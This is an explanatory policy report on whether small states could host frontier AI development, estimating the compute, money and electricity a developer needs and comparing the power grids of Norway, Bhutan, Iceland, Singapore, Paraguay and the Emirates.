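# Could a Small State Host Frontier AI? How Chips, Power, Money and Talent Limit Where AI Is Developed

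## What is needed to build a frontier AI model, and what would it mean to move it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build such models, and governments have begun to write rules for how they do it. A common objection is that these rules only drive the work abroad, because developers will move from states with strict rules to states with looser ones. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage. A regulatory haven is a state that attracts AI work by permitting what other states restrict.

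OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), a reply to a British proposal on the use of copyrighted works in training, called AI development "inherently international" and predicted that investment would flow to states whose rules encourage it, with researchers following. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already acknowledged that leading developers train outside the UK, in countries with clearer or more permissive rules, and that British copyright law does not bind them there. The think tank Onward named the United States, Japan and Singapore as such countries, and added that even Stability AI, a London company, does all its training abroad.

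The objection has some support, but the British case is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the leading developers are American and already had chips and staff at home, so Britain largely failed to attract work it had never had. OpenAI's reply also listed energy costs and planning rules for data centres among the factors that decide where a company trains its models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a legal critique of the case for loosening AI rules, cites law professor Anu Bradford's finding that shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy explain Europe's lag in technology far better than its digital regulation does. China also regulates AI, contrary to the usual account. It has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

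Companies may even have reason to move to places with stricter laws. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) described Austria's hope of attracting top AI companies to the EU, where the law looked more stable after American political decisions disrupted the developer Anthropic. Toma doubted that legal stability could outweigh the computing capacity the companies have in the United States.

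The objection holds only if the rules would burden a developer more than leaving would. The rules must also depend on where the work happens. A law can instead cover anyone who sells in a market, wherever the training took place. Some commentators cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) read parts of the EU's AI Act as an attempt to stop developers from escaping the law by relocating themselves or their models. On that reading, a developer could escape only by giving up European customers. States can also leave developers fewer places to go by agreeing on common rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, expect clubs of like-minded countries to try this, and expect national rivalry to hinder them. Finally, some state outside the rules must be able to host the work, and whether one can depends on the kind of work.

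### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. To find good values for the weights, developers need data, algorithms, and compute, which means computing capacity or the calculation done with it. They also need skilled people to combine the three.

**Pretraining** comes first. The model receives a passage of text and predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. Repeating this over a large amount of general data produces a base model with broad knowledge. Pretraining takes at least thousands of chips working on one job for weeks or months. The chips exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together.

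**Post-training** turns the base model into a capable, usable one. Much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, and a person or program scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage needs good tasks and reliable scoring as well as chips. Other firms can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further for their own purposes.

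The standard 2024 view that post-training needs far less compute than pretraining no longer holds in general. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months drew its gains from post-training alone. The research group Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less total training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training. The coding company Cursor used more compute to post-train its model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model, according to Cursor's own account as relayed by the vendor blog Digital Applied (2026).

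Researchers run **experiments** throughout development, usually on smaller models, and discard many of the methods they try. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of developers' R&D compute goes to work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. A state with only enough chips for that run would therefore have too few for the experiments needed to design it.

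**Inference** means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs many thousands. Distance from users does little to rule out a host for these chips, because sending a signal takes far less time than generating a response. In an example from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a thousand words.

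### Units of compute and power

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that many.

Developers instead use accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI calculations. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 26 times the rate of the iPad's AI processor. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) to compare them.

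xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100e. At full speed that many chips would get through 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 59 days. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In its cost estimates Epoch AI assumes that pretraining achieves 15–35% of peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5–20%. At 35% the same job takes about five and a half months.

All these chips need electricity. A modern rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 accelerators and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. A megawatt (MW) would supply about 1,000 homes, and a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) is about the average consumption of Seattle. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws a little over 25 MW before cooling. At that rate, a gigawatt could run somewhat fewer than 800,000 H100s, and fewer still if it also had to power cooling and networking.

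### Four things that can move

AI development can "move abroad" in several senses. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* lists "chips, employees, money, and IP" as what a company would have to take with it to escape American control entirely. When comparing states, it helps to separate the hardware, the company's legal seat, its people and the model weights.

*Hardware* is the chips and the data centre around them. A developer can ship chips abroad, build a new site there, or rent capacity there over the internet. The host state is the state where the data centre stands, whoever owns or uses it.

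The *legal seat* determines which state's company law and courts the firm answers to first, and it affects where the firm banks and raises money. It can be far from the hardware, as Stability AI's is.

*People* have know-how that isn't recorded in any file. They too can work far from the chips. In 2023, OpenAI opened its first foreign office, in the UK, partly for access to British researchers and engineers, though its research and engineering staff there was still small in early 2025.

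*Weights* are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy almost for free. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outsiders quickly built a family of models on them. But someone who has the weights has only one finished model, and would still need staff, experiments and chips to produce its successor.

Different laws govern each of these. As the newsletter ChinaTalk explained in June 2026, American export controls began with goods such as chips but can also cover model weights, and even the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

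### Three tests for a haven

Whether a particular state could undercut stricter rules elsewhere comes down to three questions.

1. *Can the state obtain the inputs?* It needs chips, power, money and skilled people, in amounts that depend on the activity.
2. *Is it free to be permissive?* Its suppliers may attach conditions to what they sell.
3. *Is the work it can host capable enough to matter?* A haven for weak or outdated models does little to defeat rules aimed at the frontier.

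A state has to pass all three tests. On inputs, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that only a few countries have the compute, energy and talent for frontier work. It divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips fit for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database. That figure assigns models to the countries associated with them, which may not be where the chips were, so it is better evidence of who trains frontier models than of who could host the training. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

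A state with ample money and electricity may still be unable to offer developers lax regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in a frontier regulation scheme. Under such a scheme, a state could get the chips only by giving up the lax rules meant to attract developers.

Capability is the hardest of the three to judge, because the frontier moves and models behind it can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A permissive state can start from that model without pretraining its own.

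### Compute as a point of control

The best-known argument that governments could enforce rules on AI developers is based on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute matters greatly to what frontier models can do, and that governments can in practice monitor and restrict it.

The evidence for the first claim was historical. The compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months, growing some 350-million-fold in 13 years, and developers kept paying for it because more compute had reliably produced better models. The second claim was based on four properties.

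Compute is *detectable*: a large cluster fills an industrial building and draws as much power as a town. It is *excludable*, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is out for good. It is *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. And it comes from *few suppliers*. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines, which print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the design of data-centre accelerators. Sastry and colleagues rated the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

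| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The low scores for a trained model explain why they wanted governments to act during development. Once the weights exist, a thief or a rival can run a copy on relatively few chips, possibly without anyone noticing.

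If the argument is right, it counts heavily against the haven objection, because a state that wants to host frontier training has to get goods that are hard to hide from a few firms under other governments' jurisdiction. But the argument has acknowledged weak points. Satellite images can show a data centre but not which model is running inside it. Training spread over many sites would be harder to detect. Better algorithms and chips would reduce the compute needed for a given result, and controls would give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own.

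Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress increasingly comes from efficiency as well as computing power, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released competitive models despite American export controls. Abiri repeats the widely quoted figure of $6 million for training one of these models, against roughly $100 million for American rivals, but adds that the full cost of development was probably much higher. Large developers can also apply the same efficient methods with more chips, so these methods help a poorly equipped state reach last year's capability much more than they help it catch up with the current frontier.

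The growth of post-training may be the bigger problem for the 2024 argument. US rules at the time required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which no publicly known model had yet reached. Grok 4 was later trained with about five times that many. A developer that downloads an open-weight model and adds its own reinforcement learning could stay well below such a threshold if the rule counts only the compute the developer itself used.

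## How much computing power and money does a frontier developer use?

The training run that produces a finished model uses only a small part of its developer's compute. How much computing capacity a haven would need therefore depends on what the law at home restricts. If the law restricted only the training of large models, a developer could rent chips abroad for a few months and keep its researchers, experiments and customers where they are. If it covered all of the company's development work, the developer would need a host with many times that capacity.

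### The final training run

Developers seldom disclose how much compute a run took. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification on Twitter that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Most of these models would therefore have stayed below the old American reporting threshold.

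Kaplan said "most," so there could be exceptions. The commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than the limit of 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that the company's next big pretraining run would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷, fifteen times the limit.

The hardware needed for 10²⁶ operations is easy to work out. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a developer keeps its chips at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip performs

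9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 29,000 chips. They would draw some 37 MW, or roughly 40 MW with efficient cooling.

The 40% figure is somewhat optimistic. At the 15–35% that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, the same run needs between 33,000 and 78,000 chips, and 78,000 chips would draw about 100 MW before cooling. A developer willing to train for longer could use fewer chips. At 40%, about 11,000 H100s would be enough for a nine-month run, which Epoch AI calculates is about the longest that makes economic sense.

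Renting 29,000 chips for 100 days comes to 70 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's cost estimates use rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which puts the run at $105–210 million. If the chips ran at 15% of peak speed, the run would cost about $560 million at the higher rent. For comparison, Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI.

A small state could host a run of this size if it could get the chips. According to Epoch AI, the data centre at Sines in Portugal had about 32,000 H100e in April 2026, just enough for such a run. backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and nobody outside the companies knows that precisely.

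Another reason for caution is that the 10²⁶ figure comes from a developer that had already paid for the research that made its runs so efficient. Kaplan still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### The whole budget

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, enough for almost sixty simultaneous runs like the one above. This is the best-supported figure for any big developer, because OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

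Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts gigawatts into chips by combining the power ratings of Nvidia's servers with an assumption about which generations of chip OpenAI had at each date. As a check, Epoch AI divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices for chips and got a broadly similar result. Neither estimate includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might add another 25%.

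Epoch AI has less evidence on the other developers. The table gives the later estimates from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with the main evidence for each.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's total stock, less cloud customers and other uses |
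| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's memo, cloud bills, one known campus |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's total stock, less advertising and content feeds |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its two data centres in Memphis |

The memo came from inside OpenAI and put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI knows roughly how many chips Google and Meta own, but it has to guess how many go to their frontier laboratories.

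The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take weeks or months to install. Assuming a delay of one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. Assuming two quarters, 12 million were running and the share rises to about half. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five "probably" used less than half of the world's AI compute therefore depends partly on how quickly data centres install new chips.

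A good deal of capacity is therefore used outside the leading developers, including by smaller AI companies and for recommendation systems and scientific computing. A newcomer would have to bid for it. Rents per chip-hour rose by about 30% between January and May 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI signed a series of cloud contracts. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of the second.

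Computing power and spending are also growing fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. If its computing power kept quadrupling each year, a state that reached OpenAI's 2025 level a year late would have a quarter of what OpenAI had by then.

### The largest single sites

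The largest data centres have grown almost as fast as OpenAI's budget. xAI's Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus had about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power doubles only every ten months, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

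In November 2026 the largest site was xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI had projected that the site would reach 1.1 million H100e in July. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100e at its Hyperion site by the start of 2028.

On this trend, if a state took two years to build a copy of today's largest site, the copy would be about a tenth the size of the largest site by the time it opened. The state could still host training, since the 10²⁶ run would fill less than 3% of Colossus 2. But the size gap would matter to a developer that wanted to put its largest possible run in one place.

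### What the rest of the compute does

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between R&D and inference, which is mostly serving customers. If a haven attracted only the development work, the compute that serves customers could stay where it is, though revenue from those customers pays for much of the development.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which around $500 million, or 9.6%, went to the final training runs of released models. If the same proportion held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of everything OpenAI spent on compute. The rest of the R&D money pays for experiments at several scales, failed jobs, models that the company never releases, and synthetic data, which is text that existing models generate to train new ones.

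Reinforcement learning used to post-train a released model counts as part of that model's final run, while trials of new tasks and scoring methods count as experiments. Reinforcement learning is expensive for the number of operations it involves, because the model has to write out its attempts and chips run far below their peak speed when they generate text.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, allowing a quarter's delay between spending and release. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. All these shares are measured in money. Experiments tend to use chips less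 efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably made up a larger share of the actual operations.

Epoch AI has also set out what the two companies spent in total, beside figures for Anthropic from press reports (in millions of dollars):

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
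| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

### How much could a follower skip?

A leading developer spends much of its experimental budget finding out which ideas work. Others can then try to use those ideas without repeating the experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

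Copying a method still takes trial and error. MiniMax and Z.ai do not spend most of their R&D compute on final training runs, as we would expect if copying were enough. Even a company that understood a new model perfectly on the day it came out might need three months to train its own version, and by then the leader would have made further progress. Leaders can also copy from followers, particularly those that publish their weights.

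A follower can save more through **distillation**, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers have used about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of text to transfer much of the reasoning ability of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Epoch AI thinks these exchanges may have yielded as many as 100 billion tokens.

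A distilled model is usually worse than the original, and smaller ones tend to be worse still. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to do better on the benchmarks their makers targeted than on other tasks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, though it says the evidence is patchy.

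A haven that relies on distillation would also need continued access to the best models, which may belong to companies that follow the stricter rules. Those companies could reserve the models for selected customers or keep them for their own use.

Still, even a developer that follows the frontier may worry regulators. In October 2026, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai had spent only $312 million in the first half of 2025. It had probably expanded a good deal by the time it built GLM-5.3, so the model may have cost much more than that figure suggests. But supporting a company like Z.ai would cost a state closer to hundreds of millions or a few billion dollars a year than to OpenAI's $50 billion.

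### What a site costs and who could pay

According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two recent debt deals for capacity for Anthropic's use: $34.5 billion for a little over 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, and $15.2 billion for data centres with room for 1.43 GW of equipment, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together they come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's figure, without counting any money the owners put in themselves.

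At this price the 40 MW site in the worked example would cost about $1.8 billion, and with newer chips it would have more computing power than 29,000 H100s. Building the 1.9 GW of capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost around $85 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power under long-term contracts. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can be terminated, and some payments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

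An amendment on November 10, 2026, raised Anthropic's total compute commitments to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The company has to pay even if its sales disappoint, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time.

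Only a few sovereign wealth funds are large enough to pay on this scale. By rough 2025 estimates, Norway's fund held about $2 trillion, those of Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia held close to $1 trillion each, and those of Singapore and Qatar held at least $500 billion each. A fund with $1 trillion could buy a one-gigawatt site with less than 5% of its assets.

Keeping up would be much harder, because OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, the equipment and buildings would cost about $540 billion, more than half of such a fund. Much of the equipment would also need replacing within years, while these funds are meant to last for generations. Norway's fund, the largest, may invest only abroad, so it could not pay for a site in Norway unless its rules changed.

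A host state may not need to pay for the site, because private lenders have been willing to do so. In the TPU deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic defaults. Epoch AI concludes from this that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. However, The Information described capital as the main bottleneck when it introduced a discussion with executives of three smaller cloud companies. Both may be right, since a company with a very large backer can get credit more easily.

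In Anthropic's deal, Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, guaranteed $30 billion of the equipment debt, and Google backed the rent on the data centres. The largest guaranteed part of the equipment debt pays 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed part pays 8.5%, though some of the gap exists because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Broadcom and Google are American companies that profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, and they would have little reason to support a site that put them in conflict with their own government. A rich state's fund could provide the guarantee instead, which would tie up far less cash than buying the site but leave the fund with the losses if the developer failed.

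## Which states have the electricity, cooling and sites?

Outside lenders can pay for a data centre, but the host state must have the electricity. Many small states could power a single frontier training run. Powering a gigawatt site all year is much harder, and very few could power everything a leading developer uses. National generation figures overstate how much power a data centre could use, because most of the output already has a buyer and some is generated only in the wet season.

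### One gigawatt in national terms

Companies describe the size of a data centre by its IT power or its facility power. IT power is what the chips and other computing equipment draw. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is what the site needs from the grid or its own generators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power. A data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

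The 40 MW site worked out earlier for a 10²⁶ run has efficient cooling. At the typical ratio it would need 48 MW.

A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A 40 MW site uses 0.35 TWh in a year, or about 0.1 TWh in a 100-day run. The table compares both sites, running all year, with six national grids.

| State | Generation (TWh) | Consumption (TWh) | 1 GW site as share of generation | 40 MW site as share of generation |
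|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 2025 | 192.7 | 174.5 | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Norway, 2025 | 161.8 | 138.6 | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Singapore, 2024 | 60 | 58 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Iceland, 2022 | 20.1 | Nearly all of it | 44% | 1.7% |
| Bhutan, January–October 2025 | 13.9 | Peak demand 1.47 GW | 52% | 2.1% |
| Paraguay | Capacity 8.76 GW | Peak demand 5.1 GW | 11% of capacity | 0.5% of capacity |

The Emirati figures come from the energy ministry, as reported by the newspaper Aletihad (2026). Norway's generation comes from Statistics Norway's *Lowest electricity price since 2020*, and its consumption from an unofficial count of the load on the grid in Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025*. Both Singapore figures come from *Energy Balance*, by the country's Energy Market Authority (EMA). Iceland's data come from its statistics office, via CEIC's *Iceland Electricity Production*. Bhutan's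 total, from The Bhutanese's *2025 generation better than 2024 as winter power import starts* (2025), covers ten months, as do the percentages beside it, and leaves out small plants. The Paraguay figure, from The Asunción Times' *ANDE Powers Up*, is the capacity of the country's dams. Dams don't run at full capacity all year, so a gigawatt would be more than 11% of what Paraguay actually generates.

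All six grids could supply the 40 MW site, which would be one more large industrial customer. The gigawatt site would use about 5% of Norway's or the Emirates' electricity but nearly half of Iceland's.

A whole AI developer needs even more electricity. OpenAI used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which would come to about 17 TWh over a year, a tenth of Norway's generation and over four-fifths of Iceland's. If the company reaches 12 GW in 2027, it will need 105 TWh a year, or 65% of Norway's generation and 55% of the United Arab Emirates'.

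Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20–30 GW in total by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of electricity generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Small states could host some of this capacity, but not most of it.

### Why a grid may have little to spare

Singapore generated 2 TWh more electricity than it consumed in 2024, but the power stations' own use and losses account for all of the difference. The 18 TWh gap in the Emirates would be enough for two 1 GW sites if it were all available, but it probably includes losses too. Grids also need spare capacity in case of breakdowns. Singapore's EMA requires a margin of 27%, so each extra gigawatt of peak demand would need about 1.27 GW of new capacity.

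Norway exports its surplus electricity, which was about 18 TWh in 2025, according to Electricity Maps. But that was a record year for generation, and it began with unusually full reservoirs. According to Statistics Norway, the hydrological balance, which compares the country's stored water with the historical average, fell from about 7 TWh above average in January to 4 TWh below it in December. That drop of about 11 TWh is more than a one-gigawatt site uses in a year.

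The location of power within a country also matters. In 2025, wholesale electricity prices in south-west Norway were more than seven times those in the north, which had plenty of water for hydropower but little capacity to send electricity south. A developer that built in the north could use power that is hard to send elsewhere, rather than competing with Norwegian households and foreign buyers for power in the south.

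The price of electricity would hardly matter to a developer. Norway's power-intensive industries paid an average of 0.42 kroner per kilowatt-hour in 2025, before grid charges and taxes. At that price, a year's electricity for a one-gigawatt site would cost 3.7 billion kroner, or about $370 million at ten kroner to the dollar. That is little more than 1% of the $30 billion it costs to build the site. An AI developer could therefore outbid almost any other industrial user, but finding enough available power would be harder.

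**Dry seasons.** A country's annual electricity output can be misleading when supply varies by season, as it does in Bhutan. Bhutan's rivers run high in summer, when its dams produced up to 3,600 MW in 2025, and low in winter, when the newspaper *The Bhutanese* expected output to fall to 650–700 MW. Demand had already reached 1,470 MW and was expected to pass 1,600 MW that winter. *Energy sector in Bhutan* (Tshering, 2025), a presentation from the country's Department of Energy, reports that peak demand exceeded firm power, the output a system can guarantee at any time, by 130% in 2023 and 65% in 2024.

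A gigawatt site needs about 730 GWh in an average month. Bhutan's total reported generation was 499 GWh in January 2025, 397 GWh in February and 486 GWh in March, according to Business Bhutan's *Electricity fosters structural transformation of the Economy*. Bhutan could probably run the site in summer by giving up electricity exports, but tens of billions of dollars of equipment would then sit idle for much of the year. It could easily power the 40 MW run, which could start in June and finish before the rivers fell.

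Bhutan fills the winter gap with imports from India, which approved up to 1,200 MW for the winter of 2025–26. A data centre needs power at every hour, but India discourages exports during the four-hour evening peak, according to The Bhutanese's *P II and others 233 MW winter contribution to be wiped out*. Bhutan's dams hold back water during the day to generate power for that peak. India has further leverage because it financed most of the dams. Projects agreed between the two governments account for 3,156 MW of Bhutan's roughly 3,600 MW, according to the Embassy of India, Thimphu. If India objected to what a Bhutanese data centre was doing, it could make the winters very difficult.

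New dams will supply Bhutan with less power than their rated capacity. The planned 1,125 MW Dorjilung project should generate about 4,500 GWh a year, an average of 514 MW. Bhutan intends to export 80% of that to India, according to The Bhutanese's *Dorjilung Hydroelectric Power Project to export 80 percent of generated electricity*, which leaves about 100 MW for domestic use. However, the government plans to have 16 GW of hydropower and 2.5 GW of solar by 2034.

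**Grid stability.** Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. If a very large customer disconnects without warning, the grid's frequency rises and generators may shut down to avoid damage. In July 2024, a power line fault in Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 MW to switch to backup supplies almost at once. The eastern American grid, which has hundreds of gigawatts of generation, absorbed the loss of demand. Bhutan's total demand has never been much higher than 1,500 MW.

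Iceland generates 2.3 GW on average and has no power cable to another country. Even if it built new power stations for a gigawatt site, the site would make up almost a third of national demand, and one fault could disconnect it from the grid. Training can also make the load swing sharply within seconds, because thousands of chips calculate and pause in step. Developers can smooth these swings with batteries and software, and can divide a site into blocks with separate connections. These measures add to the cost, but the operator of a small grid would probably insist on them.

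Losing a power station can leave the grid short of electricity. Singapore's Energy Market Authority has two 340 MW gas turbines that can start in under ten minutes when supply fails. Together they would meet about two-thirds of the demand of a one-gigawatt site.

Paraguay seems to have the most spare generating capacity of the small states in the table. It has a half share in two large dams, Itaipú with Brazil and Yacyretá with Argentina, and about 3,700 MW of its capacity was unused at the peak demand reported by The Asunción Times. But demand had been growing by about 9% a year, and at that rate peak demand would reach installed capacity in a little over six years.

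Officials already expect to need up to 800 MW of new capacity in the coming years, according to the trade publication Strategic Energy, and the state utility plans to add 400–500 MW a year. A one-gigawatt site would use at least two years of the utility's planned additions.

Factories often have first claim on cheap hydropower. Aluminium smelters take most of Iceland's. In Bhutan, manufacturing uses more than three-quarters of the electricity consumed in the country, and total consumption rose by nearly 29% in 2024, the public broadcaster BBS (2025) reported. A government determined to host a data centre could let a smelter's contract lapse and give the smelter's power to the developer. Diverting power from households would be harder. Norway subsidises electricity bills, and in October 2025 it began offering households a fixed price, which by February 2026 covered about 55% of household consumption.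 If the government let data centres push up prices in the south, it would have to cover the increase through that scheme or risk losing votes.

Developers can also get a grid connection sooner by agreeing to cut their demand when power is short. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a data centre cuts its load 1–5% of the time, or at most about 18 days a year. This works well for brief shortages, such as those on a few hot afternoons, but would do little for Bhutan, which had to import power from 18 November 2024 to 27 April 2025.

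### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid many of these limits by building its own power station next to the data centre. Most choose gas turbines, which are fairly cheap and quick to build and can run day and night. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later for more power. American developers are adopting on-site generation faster than those in most other large economies, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), but they still depend on scarce turbines and a gas supply.

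Singapore's power stations burned 393,748 terajoules of gas in 2024 to generate most of the country's 60 TWh of electricity. At the same efficiency, a gigawatt site running on gas would burn at least 57,000 terajoules a year, nearly as much as Singapore's factories, businesses and homes use directly. Delivering that much by sea would take roughly fifteen large tankers of liquefied gas a year. Smaller turbines are easier to install quickly but are generally less efficient, so they would burn more.

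States with their own gas have an advantage. Trinidad and Tobago, which generates nearly all its electricity from gas, signed agreements with American technology companies in July 2026 that could lead to data centres there. GZERO Media (2026) reports that critics questioned whether a country of 1.5 million people could provide enough electricity and water for them.

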